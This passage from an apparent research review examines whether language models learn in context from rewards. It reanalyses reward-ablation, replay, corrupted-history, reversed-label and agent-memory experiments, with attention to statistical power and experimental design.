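Monea and colleagues gave the model a long series of different questions instead of repeated tries at one. In Banking77, each query is a message from a bank customer, and the model had to name which of 77 categories it belongs to. CLINC150 has 150 categories. The prompt never listed the categories, but the program restricted the model's output to permitted answers. After each answer, the program added a sentence to the history stating whether the answer was correct. Every 500 queries, the researchers measured accuracy on 500 separate test queries.

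The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, after about 10,000 queries. "Full" means that the prompt contained as much of the stored history as fitted. "Sampled" means that it contained a random tenth of the history, redrawn for each query.

| History and rewards | Banking77, full | Banking77, sampled | CLINC150, full | CLINC150, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any history | 15–16 | 17 | 9 | 25 |
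| Correct attempts only | 65 | 66 | 84 | 81 |
| All attempts, true rewards | 18 | 46 | 17 | 58 |
| All attempts, one reward in ten reversed | 17 | 39 | 15 | 59 |
| All attempts, rewards reversed | 10 | 28 | 10 | 45 |
| All attempts, rewards omitted | 3 | 31 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong attempts only | 6 | 21 | 8 | 21 |

Monea and colleagues call the gains with omitted or reversed rewards negligible and conclude that the reward drives the learning. With the full history, accuracy without rewards fell well below its starting point, so their description is if anything too mild. But the description doesn't fit the sampled history, where accuracy rose by 14 points on both tasks without rewards.

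The sampled results also show roughly how much of the gain comes from the reward text and how much from the filter. On Banking77, accuracy rises from 17% to 31% with a history that has no rewards, to 46% when the program adds true rewards as text, and to 66% when it also filters out the wrong attempts. On CLINC150, the same steps raise accuracy from 25% to 39%, 58% and 81%. The text adds 15 to 19 points and the filter another 20 to 23. The standard error of a difference between two of these figures is about three points from test sampling alone, so both effects are well outside that noise. The division is approximate because the histories accumulated separately. A model that answers better also leaves itself better examples, which adds to the apparent effect of the text.

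Reversed rewards did surprisingly little harm in the sampled condition. Accuracy was three points lower than with omitted rewards on Banking77 and six points higher on CLINC150. A model that followed the reversed rewards should have done clearly worse on both. The model may have been able to identify wrong answers from category names such as "change pin", in which case it could have discounted positive rewards for them.

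The strong result for correct attempts can be explained by how much information they provide. If all 77 categories are equally likely, learning that an answer is correct provides log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits. Learning that it is wrong rules out only one category and provides log₂(77/76), or about 0.02 bits, so even an ideal learner would gain little from a single failure here. The model learned almost nothing from wrong attempts, but it might still be able to learn from failure in tasks where failures are more informative.

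Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with arbitrary labels, each made of the word "label" and a number, so that prior knowledge could not reveal which one stood for a lost card. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 0.8% to 27.6% on CLINC150 when the history kept only correct attempts. Without rewards, it did not improve.

This leaves little doubt that the system learns from reward, but it doesn't show that the model reads the reward. A program that guessed at random among 150 labels would be right about 67 times in 10,000 queries. If the program stored only its correct answers, an ordinary in-context learner could start generalising from them, get more answers right and so add more examples. Monea and colleagues reply that this still differs from ordinary in-context learning, because the model has to find the right answers itself instead of receiving them from an annotator. That fairly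 describes the whole loop, in which the filter decides what counts as a right answer.

Neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Qwen2.5-7B learned the arbitrary labels when the history included every attempt and the rewards appeared only as text. On the four tasks with 50 or more labels, their final accuracy was 3% or less, compared with 14% to 62% when the history included only correct attempts. Every success in the unfiltered history carried a sentence confirming that it was correct, so a careful reader could have picked out the useful examples, but these two models couldn't do this well enough to learn.

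### Almost no effect on code and simulated science

Kwon and colleagues altered the rewards in a loop in which Qwen-3.5-9B attempts the same task many times. They had already compared this loop with repeated sampling. They used 40 problems each from ScienceWorld, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and ran each condition three times. On the Python problems (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), the prompt held at most ten past attempts, which the program picked at random once there were more than ten.

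Omitting the rewards or replacing them with random ones produced nearly the same learning curves as true rewards on all three benchmarks. Reversing the rewards lowered the curves slightly on the Python problems, but they stayed well above the scores without any history. The ScienceWorld result is more striking because the prompt there included an explicit instruction to avoid low-return behaviour and imitate high-return behaviour. The Python prompt described the numbers as test success rates but included no instruction to use them. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results on ScienceWorld.

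Verbal rewards had more effect than numerical ones. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the ScienceWorld scores with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", true rewards worked about as well as before, but reversed rewards now clearly hurt performance. The model must therefore have used the verbal rewards to some extent.

All these experiments used an *accumulating history*, in which the prompt for each new attempt includes the earlier ones. Reward effects can then build up, because a reward that improves the second attempt also improves the history for the third. Chance differences can build up too: if one run happens to find a good program in round 3, that program can help it in all later rounds, whatever the rewards. The conditions soon differ in the attempts in their histories as well as in their rewards.

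A *fixed history* removes this difference. The experimenter collects a set of attempts once, puts the same set in every prompt and changes only the rewards. This isolates the direct effect of the reward on the next answer but leaves out any benefit that takes several rounds to develop. A fixed history is therefore the right choice for testing whether the model responds to the reward, but an accumulating history is better for testing whether the loop depends on it.

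The six-model experiment described earlier used a fixed history of this kind, with five attempts at each of 60 Python problems. Kwon and colleagues averaged 15 new answers per condition and problem (five for each of three random seeds). They called a result *reward-sensitive* if true rewards beat the no-history baseline, random rewards and reversed rewards, and *reward-agnostic* if true rewards beat the baseline but not both kinds of false reward.

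| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 model-problem pairs were reward-sensitive, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that the reward has little direct influence. But 14 is fewer than chance would produce if rewards had no effect. If the true, random and reversed rewards were interchangeable and their scores never tied, the true rewards would score highest in at least 49 pairs, a third of the 147 that improved.

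The most likely explanation is that ties are common and the rule counts them as reward-agnostic. If a model solves a problem in all 15 answers under every condition, the result gives no evidence about whether the rewards mattered, but the rule still counts it as reward-agnostic. The 133 pairs are therefore a mixture of cases where false rewards worked as well as true ones and cases where the test could not detect a difference. It would be much more informative to exclude problems that the model always or never solves and report the average difference between conditions on the rest.

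The same classification gave a different result for the accumulating history, where about half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive. That is more than a third, but with only 40 problems the difference could still be due to chance.

### How small an effect the test could detect

For the accumulating history, Kwon and colleagues also compared the final scores statistically. They averaged the three runs for each problem and took the difference between two conditions, giving 40 paired differences per benchmark. A positive difference means true rewards did better.

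| Benchmark | Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (scores from 0 to 1) | True minus random | 0.028 | −0.042 to 0.098 |
| MBPP+ | True minus omitted | 0.014 | −0.064 to 0.091 |
| HumanEval+ (scores from 0 to 1) | True minus random | 0.005 | −0.064 to 0.075 |
| HumanEval+ | True minus omitted | 0.037 | −0.056 to 0.130 |
| ScienceWorld (final scores span about 80 points) | True minus random | −0.76 | −9.40 to 7.86 |
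| ScienceWorld | True minus omitted | 1.96 | −6.73 to 10.64 |

None of the tested differences is significant. The tests don't compare true with reversed rewards, the one comparison where the curves for the Python problems show a gap.

A non-significant result means little unless the test had a good chance of finding a real effect. This chance is called *power*, and the published interval is enough to estimate it. A 95% interval for 40 paired differences extends about 2.02 standard errors on each side of the average. For true minus random on MBPP+, it extends 0.070, so the standard deviation s of the paired differences is

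s ≈ 0.070 × √40 / 2.02 ≈ 0.22.

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or

2.8 × 0.22 / √40 ≈ 0.10.

The experiment could therefore reliably detect only a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of tests passed. If true rewards really were worth three points, close to the difference observed, the test would have found a significant effect only about 14% of the time. Reaching 80% power for a difference of 0.03 would take

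n ≈ (2.8 × 0.22 / 0.03)² ≈ 420 problems.

More runs per problem could replace some of those extra problems. The standard deviation of 0.22 includes both real differences between problems and chance variation between runs, and averaging over more runs reduces the chance variation. If the standard deviation came entirely from chance, the original 40 problems would be enough with 30 runs per condition instead of three.

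"No significant difference" is also a weaker claim than "shown to be equivalent". To show equivalence, the experimenter first decides how large a difference would matter, then usually checks that the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. For true minus random reward on MBPP+, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09, which shows equivalence within a margin of 0.10 but not 0.05. If the true difference were zero, an experiment would need about 460 problems for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.03.

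Kwon and colleagues call the conditions indistinguishable but do not claim that the effect is zero. They add that even the upper ends of the intervals are small compared with the total gain from the history. However, the upper ends include 9.8 and 13.0 percentage points on the Python problems, and effects that large would matter in practice.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) shows how to set a bound in advance. An agent had earlier used one of two tools, and the researcher assigned that run's success or failure while keeping the choice of tool fixed. A model wrote a lesson from the run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool. Before collecting data, Nakayashiki set a bound of 0.10 on the extra influence of the outcome through the lesson. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the estimate was 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005). Nakayashiki reports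 this as an effect below the bound and says it doesn't prove the absence of harm.

### Why the results might differ

Much of the conflict disappears when the effect of filtering attempts is separated from the effect of changing the text. Monea and colleagues got their largest effect from storing only correct attempts, which Kwon and colleagues didn't do in their main experiments. Kwon and colleagues did select attempts by reward in a side experiment on the Python problems, where showing the highest-rewarded attempts worked better than showing the lowest-rewarded ones. Filtering can therefore help even where changing the text makes little difference.

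But the text alone still added 15 to 19 points in classification, which is above every interval for the Python problems. The type of task may explain the difference. When the model retries the same problem, it can reuse whatever looks right in an earlier attempt, even an unlabelled one. When each query is new, earlier attempts help mainly by showing which category goes with which kind of message. A wrong example then teaches a wrong rule, so the model has more to gain from knowing which examples are correct.

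Prior knowledge probably matters too. Without rewards, a sampled history raised accuracy by 14 points when the category names were meaningful, but did not improve it when the labels were arbitrary. A model that knows Python can likewise judge many programs without seeing their test results, which makes the reward partly redundant. A good test would be a programming task with an arbitrary requirement that the task description never mentions, such as an unusual order for the output. The model could find the requirement only through the rewards, so ablating them should hurt any model that uses them.

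The studies also worded the reward differently. Monea and colleagues used sentences, whereas Kwon and colleagues mostly used numbers and saw a clear effect of reversal when they switched to words. Recent models also respond more to an interpretation of an outcome than to the outcome itself. Nakayashiki tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. When the prompt reported a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one in 0.4% of cases if they also read an irrelevant note and in 11.6% if they also read the lesson written from that failure. Ignoring the failure was reasonable because the log covered at least 180 earlier runs of each tool, so this result is about how outcomes influence choices, not whether rewards improve them.

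Model size can't explain why Monea and colleagues found a large effect and Kwon and colleagues a small one, because both used Llama 3.1 8B. Size could still matter for stronger models. Monea and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size across versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but they measured this with histories that contained only correct attempts. When the history included every attempt, even the largest version tended to improve over time on only one of five tasks. Kwon and colleagues didn't test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters. The reward ablations on task performance therefore don't cover the strongest models of 2026.

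The disagreement between Kwon and colleagues and Song and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both used repeated tasks, changed only the text and tested on ScienceWorld. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, gave a reward after each action and set the rewards to zero. Kwon and colleagues used smaller open models, gave the total return of each past attempt, and omitted, randomised or reversed it. Neither group compared zeros with omission under the same instruction, so misleading zeros remain a plausible cause of the drop. Limited statistical power may also explain the disagreement. By the same calculation as for MBPP+, the ScienceWorld comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, so a smaller drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

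### Random rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning

Conventional RL can improve some language models even when the rewards are random. So if random rewards work as well as true ones in a reward ablation, that doesn't by itself rule out reinforcement learning. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published versions from different stages of its training.

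Mao and colleagues took one version of the model from the end of general pretraining and one from early in the next stage, which adds more high-quality and task-focused text. They trained both on the same answers to arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. When the later version had generated the answers, its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs. The earlier version started at 2.5% and gained 2.9 points. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the model being trained. They suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen a useful ability that the model already has but rarely uses.

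The averages are more reliable here than the best runs. One run of the later version reached 80%, but it was one of 16, and their average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run by accuracy requires the correct answers, so the choice of run adds information about correctness even though the training rewards were random.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens during training. A version of OLMo-2 improved from 20.5% accuracy on real problems to as much as 68.5% when the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Its accuracy never exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction contained no answers, but it apparently brought out relevant behaviour that the random rewards could then reinforce.

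An ablation tests whether an improvement depends on the reward, but it doesn't identify the algorithm behind the improvement. A model could apply an RL update to its history and still improve with random rewards, because the updates bring out an ability it already had. That improvement would not count as ICRL, because it would not come from the information in the rewards. A drop in performance under false rewards doesn't identify the algorithm either, since it would also occur if the model filtered its history by reward and then used ordinary in-context learning.

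## Measuring whether the model only imitates its past attempts

Reward ablations compare scores, which only indirectly show how the model uses its history. Replay, meaning how often the model repeats its past attempts, is more direct evidence. A reinforcement learner should repeat high-reward attempts more and low-reward ones less, whereas an imitator should repeat whatever it is shown. Two simple formulas make these predictions precise.

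Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the model writes attempt τ with no history in its prompt. One common form of RL favours high rewards but penalises the policy for moving far from π₀. Its solution is

π_RL(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β),

where r(τ) is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A higher reward makes the attempt more likely. A simple imitator instead copies one of the n distinct attempts in its history with probability λ and otherwise ignores the history. For each of those attempts,

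π_imitator(τ) = (1 − λ) × π₀(τ) + λ/n,

and the reward plays no part. Reversing one attempt's reward therefore tells the two apart.

### Two measures of replay

Kwon and colleagues ran this test on Qwen-3.5-9B. For each Python problem, they drew ten independent attempts, put them in a fixed history, and tracked the attempt with the lowest reward (the "worst") and the one with the highest (the "best").

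Their first measure is the *leave-one-out difference*,

ΔLOO(τ) = log π(τ | history with τ) − log π(τ | history without τ),

averaged over the tokens of the attempt (a token is a word or part of one). The model doesn't have to generate anything for this. The experimenter feeds it the finished program and reads off the probability it gave to each token.

For example, a model might give the three tokens of a program probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 when that program is not in the history. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −0.61. With the program in the history, the probabilities might rise to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, whose logarithms average −0.28. ΔLOO is the difference between the two averages, 0.33, which means that the tokens became about 1.4 times as likely on average (e^0.33). The probability of the whole program rose from 0.16 to 0.43, a factor of 2.7.

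The second measure checks how often the programs the model writes match its past attempts. Kwon and colleagues sampled 500 programs per condition and compared their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure but not its layout. The *target replay rate* is the share of new programs that match the tracked attempt, and the *memory replay rate* is the share that match any of the ten past attempts. For example, if the tracked attempt is the best one, and 15 of the 500 programs match it while 150 match any of the ten, the rates are 3% and 30%.

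Replay rates need a baseline, because a model often writes the same program twice without seeing the first one. When the model was shown no history, 16.3% of its new programs matched one of the ten attempts.

ΔLOO can mislead in a different way. A token that already has a probability of 0.95 can add at most 0.05 to ΔLOO, whereas a token at 0.3 can add up to 1.2. Unusual attempts can therefore gain more than typical ones, and bad attempts are often unusual. Comparing ΔLOO for the same attempt under different rewards avoids this problem.

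### What showing an attempt does and what its reward adds

Showing the ten attempts without rewards raised the memory replay rate from 16.3% to 34.3%. In the simple imitation formula, this increase corresponds to λ ≈ 0.22, so the model would be copying outright about one time in five. With this λ, the formula predicts replay rates of 2.7% for the worst attempt and 3.0% for the best. The measured rates were 3.1% and 1.8%, so without rewards the model did not favour the better attempt.

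The table shows what happened to the same two attempts under different rewards.

| Rewards in the history | ΔLOO, worst | ΔLOO, best | Worst replayed | Best replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Omitted | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True, in words | 0.404 | 0.151 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| All zero | 0.407 | 0.147 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
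| Random | 0.417 | 0.153 | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| All reversed | 0.494 | 0.151 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Reversed for the tracked attempt | 0.474 | 0.146 | 3.0% or 3.6% | 1.6% or 2.4% |

The last row has two replay rates for each attempt because the main text and the appendix disagree.

With true rewards, the model repeated the best attempt more often than the worst, reversing the order of the two replay rates. True rewards also produced the lowest ΔLOO of the seven reward conditions for the worst attempt and the highest for the best. If the conditions were interchangeable and the two attempts independent, this would happen about once in 49 times. Kwon and colleagues accept that the model responds to the reward in the direction RL predicts, but they object that the response is small.

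How small the reward's effect is depends on the comparison. The reported maximum change of 0.058 is between no reward (0.416) and a falsely high one (0.474), and is about 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt at all. The change from the true reward to the reversed one is 0.114, or 27% of that effect.

The replay rates are even less one-sided. Showing the worst attempt raised its replay rate by 2.4 points, and including its low reward lowered the rate by only 0.6. Showing the best attempt raised its replay rate by 0.7 points, and including its high reward raised it by another 1.2, so the reward had a larger effect than the exposure.

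These rates come without error margins. If each rate were based on 500 programs, a rate of 3% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and none of the reward effects would be distinguishable from noise. The sample was probably larger, since 0.7% of 500 is not a whole number, but programs for the same problem are not independent evidence. The agreement across conditions is more convincing than any single difference, though every comparison with true rewards uses the same measurement of the true-reward condition.

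The two measures also can't be converted into each other. A change of 0.058 per token makes a 100-token program about 330 times as likely (e^5.8), yet the replay rate for the worst attempt hardly changed in that comparison. An average of logarithms heavily weights tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, whereas the replay rate depends mostly on programs the model was already fairly likely to write.

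### Position, copies and instructions

Kwon and colleagues also changed other things about the prompt while keeping the true rewards. The memory replay rates in the last column come from the runs that tracked the best attempt.

| Change to the prompt | Worst replayed | Best replayed | Any attempt replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Tracked attempt first | 2.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
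| Tracked attempt last | 3.2% | 13.2% or 14.9% | 41.9% |
| Five more copies of it | 3.5% | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 2.4% | 2.3% | 30.0% |
| Short written reasoning before the answer | 1.3% | 5.7% | 28.6% |
| Written reflection added | 1.4% | 3.0% | 18.1% |
| Written reflection instead of the attempts | 0.5% | 1.9% | 11.7% |

Placing the best attempt last raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2% in the main text, or to 14.9% in the appendix. The appendix's prose attributes the increase to the worst attempt, but both tables attribute it to the best. Either increase is far larger than any change produced by reward, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward.

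That conclusion needs a qualification, because putting the worst attempt last barely made the model repeat it more. A model that simply copied whatever came last would have repeated both the best and the worst attempts more. The model may copy the last attempt when its reward is high, in which case this experiment shows that the reward affects what it copies. Or it may recognise good code without using the reward. Putting the best attempt last with a *low* reward would distinguish these explanations, but Kwon and colleagues don't report that condition. The same doubt applies to the results with extra copies.

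Position also looks less dominant when measured by ΔLOO. Moving the worst attempt to the end raised its ΔLOO by 0.105, slightly less than reversing its reward did. The best attempt's ΔLOO changed by 0.065 when its position changed and by 0.028 when its reward changed.

The instruction not to imitate repeated failures and to try a meaningfully different direction lowered the memory replay rate by only half a percentage point. Setting every reward to zero lowered it to about 27%, still far above the 16.3% that the model reaches with no history. So a history full of failures may keep the model's new attempts close to those failures, even if the experimenter labels them as failures and asks for something new. This matters for any loop that stores failures to encourage exploration.

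Written text about the attempts worked better than either. When the prompt contained both the attempts and a reflection on what went wrong, the memory replay rate fell to 18%, close to the level without history, while the rate for the best attempt stayed at 3.0%. When the model wrote a short thought before answering, it repeated the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst. Kwon and colleagues did not run the reasoning condition without rewards, so the model may have been judging the programs itself rather than using the rewards. Still, in their main conditions the model writes the program straight away, whereas the strongest current models usually reason first.

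### Corrupted histories

If the model imitates its history, the next question is what it takes from it. Kwon and colleagues damaged the attempts in several ways and measured the average score with a fixed history of ten:

- *Shuffled* attempts keep their first and last parts and have the middle in random order.
- *Crossed* attempts alternate between pieces of two attempts. Most of the resulting programs don't run.
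- *Broken* programs contain a random token that causes a syntax error.
- *Other-task* histories contain real attempts at a different problem.
- *Random-action* histories contain arbitrary valid actions, or random code tokens for the Python problems.

They used MBPP, where the score is the share of tests passed, and ScienceWorld, where failures can push the score below zero.

| History | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
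|---|---|---|
| Attempts from independent sampling | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from the feedback loop | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Loop attempts, shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Loop attempts, crossed | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Loop attempts, broken | 0.242 | – |
| Other-task attempts | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random actions or tokens | 0.102 | −68.2 |

The damaged attempts worked about as well as the intact ones, so Kwon and colleagues infer that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt rather than its meaning. They see the clearest evidence in ScienceWorld, where shuffling the actions should ruin a plan.

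ScienceWorld is the weaker case. The intact loop history scored −42.2 there, practically the same as attempts at a different task (−43.0) and clearly worse than independently sampled attempts. Damaging the history therefore had practically no measured benefit to remove. The experiment also has no condition without a history, so it can't show whether any of these histories helped.

On MBPP, the model scored twice as high with the intact history as with the other-task history, and damaged versions of the intact history kept that advantage even when their programs couldn't run. Some of the gap may come from irrelevant programs lowering the score, which is another reason to include a condition without history.

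However, a broken program still contains plenty of meaning. The whole algorithm is still readable despite one stray token, and shuffled lines still include the right formula. In ScienceWorld, shuffled actions still show which objects and actions the task involves, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. The tests show that attempts don't have to be in order or free of errors to be useful. To test whether their meaning matters, an experimenter could replace only the key formula in each program with a wrong one, so that the program still runs but gives wrong answers.

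The first two rows of the table are separate evidence against the RL account. If rewards had led the model to make better attempts during the loop, the loop's final history should be a better prompt than ten independent attempts. The history was no better on MBPP and about ten points worse on ScienceWorld.

### The precedent from random and reversed labels

Kwon and colleagues compare their results with an older finding about ordinary in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a classification or multiple-choice task and replaced the correct labels with random ones. This usually lowered performance by zero to five percentage points across language models from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance often fell further when they replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points), or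 when they used random English words as labels and the models predicted the label directly (5 to 16 points). Min and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly show the model what texts, labels and format the task uses, and that the model has already learned how the texts and labels correspond.

Their experiment includes a prompt with no examples as a baseline, which the corruption test lacks. Examples with correct labels generally beat that baseline, so random labels preserved a real gain. There were exceptions, including a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial phrases.

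The analogy between labels and rewards is also imperfect, because a label is the answer itself and a reward is a judgement of an answer. Randomising a label puts a wrong answer in the prompt, which is more like corrupting an attempt than falsifying its reward.

After using random labels to test whether the model needs the link between texts and labels, an experimenter can consistently reverse the labels to test whether it follows that link when it contradicts what the words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on binary tasks, for example by calling every positive film review negative. They kept the original answer key, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell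 from 90.3% to 22.5%. Training mattered as well as size. Versions of Google's PaLM with additional training to follow instructions never fell below chance, while the versions without it fell as low as 31%.

Later work mostly supports the link with size but suggests a less sharp threshold. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B eight film reviews with reversed labels, and its accuracy fell from over 92% to between 47% and 48%. The model no longer followed the labels' usual meaning, but it had not adopted the reversed meaning either. The paper's main result is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate is zero by definition because it counts only answers that match both the correct label and its opposite. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the preference for the reversed label grew steadily with size, from about zero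 in the smallest model to 1.05 in log-probability at 8 billion parameters, or odds of nearly 3 to 1.

Whether a model learns reversed labels also depends on the task and the number of examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with just over a billion parameters learned reversed labels on tasks about the content of a given text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

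Copying can also be much cruder than Min and colleagues' result suggests. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) confirmed that random labels do little harm but found that identical labels do severe harm. After eight examples all labelled "cat", six models of up to 8 billion parameters recognised descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time. When the labels were instead a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This second result can't be defended, as the first could, as a sensible inference that the answer is always "cat". The models had no instruction training, and the effect was weaker in one chat model. A feedback loop that keeps recording the same wrong answer could cause the same failure.

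If larger models follow labels more, they may also follow rewards more. The label experiments make that plausible but don't test it.

### Agents that copy stored experience

An agent is a program that lets a language model act over several steps. Many agents store past tasks and show the model the most similar ones when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans the path of a car and one identifies attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, a tendency the paper calls *experience-following*.

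The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. A replay baseline like the one Kwon and colleagues used would help. The agent would also do each task without the stored example, and the experimenter would check how much less its output resembled that example.

Xiong and colleagues provide stronger evidence by varying what the agent stores. Each agent started with the same examples, then stored either none of its own attempts, all of them, only those that a language model approved, or only those that matched the correct answer.

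| Attempts added | Patient records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Correct only | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every attempt made two of the agents perform worse than adding none, as one would expect if they imitated their own mistakes. Adding only correct attempts helped all three agents. Here, as in Monea and colleagues' classification experiments, an attempt's outcome affects the agent by determining whether the attempt is added.

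An error can also influence later tasks if the agent writes it into a new summary or rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from an error that affects only the agent's next action. Agents copy successes more reliably than they learn from failures. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents did not consistently learn from their own failures across environments.

Newer models don't follow everything in their memory, though. In Nakayashiki's tool-choice experiment, models given lessons written from a chance failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the prompt reported that the previous run had succeeded, so they were combining the stored advice with the reported outcome. Six of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, were clearly swayed by such lessons, while the effect in the other five, all Claude or GPT models,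 stayed below the study's bound of ten percentage points. The experiment doesn't measure replay, because the models were given written lessons rather than raw attempts.

### How far the replay evidence goes

Kwon and colleagues' data show that changing a reward has a small effect, in the right direction, on what the model is likely to repeat. A model that only imitated its past attempts would not show this effect, so it supports the claim that the model uses the reward. ICRL also requires the model's choices to improve as a result, and their reward ablations found little sign of that.

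Exact replay is also a narrow measure of learning, because it could miss the most useful response to a reward. If the best program in the history passes 80% of its tests, a good learner should fix it rather than repeat it. The fixed program would have a different syntax tree, so it would not count as a replay even if nine of its ten lines came from the old one.

This defence doesn't apply to programs that pass every test. A model trying to maximise reward could copy such a program, but the replay rate was only 3%. The prompt didn't include an instruction to maximise reward, which may partly explain the low rate.

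A measure of partial reuse would be fairer to both sides. For each new program, the experimenter could calculate the share of its lines that also appear in the best attempt and subtract the share that appear in the worst. The next step is to swap the rewards of those two attempts and measure the same difference again:

reward effect = (share from best − share from worst) with true rewards − (share from best − share from worst) with swapped rewards.

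A model would score zero if it imitated its past attempts and ignored their rewards, or if it recognised good code without using the rewards, because the programs are the same in both conditions. It would score above zero if it built on whichever attempt had the higher reward, even if it never repeated an attempt exactly.

The replay results also come from a single model with 9 billion parameters, tested on short Python problems. Kwon and colleagues tested no models with more than 100 billion parameters. Model size and written reasoning both seem to affect how models use their examples, so replay could look quite different in the strongest models of 2026.

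## Varying how much history the model sees

Two of the five signs in Song and colleagues' duck test concern the amount of history. Performance should rise as the history grows and fall when the program cuts it short. A model that only imitates its past attempts could show both signs, because a longer history gives it more to imitate. The experimenter therefore has to know which quantities a change in "context length" affects, since the phrase can refer to four different ones.

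### Four quantities and how to vary each one alone

Suppose a model has made 50 attempts over 50 rounds of a loop, and the next prompt shows the latest ten. An experiment could vary the number of attempts made, the number shown, the rule for choosing which to show, or the number of tokens they take up. In an ordinary loop, both attempt counts and the token count grow together, and the mix of attempts changes too. The table gives a design that changes each of these four factors separately.

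| Quantity | What the experimenter varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made | Ten random attempts from the first 10, 20 or 50 of a run | Number shown, tokens |
| Attempts shown | 2, 5, 10 or 20 random attempts from one fixed pool | Pool, tokens (with padding) |
| Which attempts | The best ten, latest ten or random ten of the same 50 | Pool, number shown, tokens |
| Tokens | Irrelevant text added to the same ten attempts | The attempts themselves |

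In the first design the draw has to be random, because the best ten of 50 attempts are usually better than the best ten of 20, even if the model never learns anything. In all four designs the order of the attempts should be random too, since the position of an attempt affects how often the model repeats it.

When a model's weights are fixed, earlier attempts can affect later ones only through the prompt. *VLRLA* (2026) shows this with a robot-control model, whose success rate gradually improved as new experience entered its history. When the researchers instead reused the first attempt's history in every later one, the success rate rose once and then stayed flat. It stayed near zero when they blanked the history.

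Padding is the hardest part to get right, because irrelevant text can distract the model as well as lengthen the prompt. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has a useful design for conversations, which replaces the model's earlier replies either with a short neutral text or with the same text repeated to the original's word count. Comparing the original with the long neutral version isolates the effect of the replies' content, and comparing the two neutral versions isolates the effect of length. An experimenter could match token counts instead, since equal word counts give only roughly equal token counts.

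### Keeping only the latest three attempts

In their short-history test, Song and colleagues kept only the latest three attempts in the prompt. They report that performance dropped and show this in curves of the running maximum, but they give no numbers.

This cut changes everything in the table except the number of attempts made. At round 50, the prompt is much shorter, holds three attempts instead of up to 49, and has probably lost the best one. If good and bad attempts came in random order, the best of 49 would be among the latest three 6% of the time (3/49). The running maximum still counts that attempt, but the model can no longer build on it. The preset variant makes this worse because its instructions alternate, so before each round that asks for the best possible response, two of the latest three attempts come from rounds that asked for something completely different.

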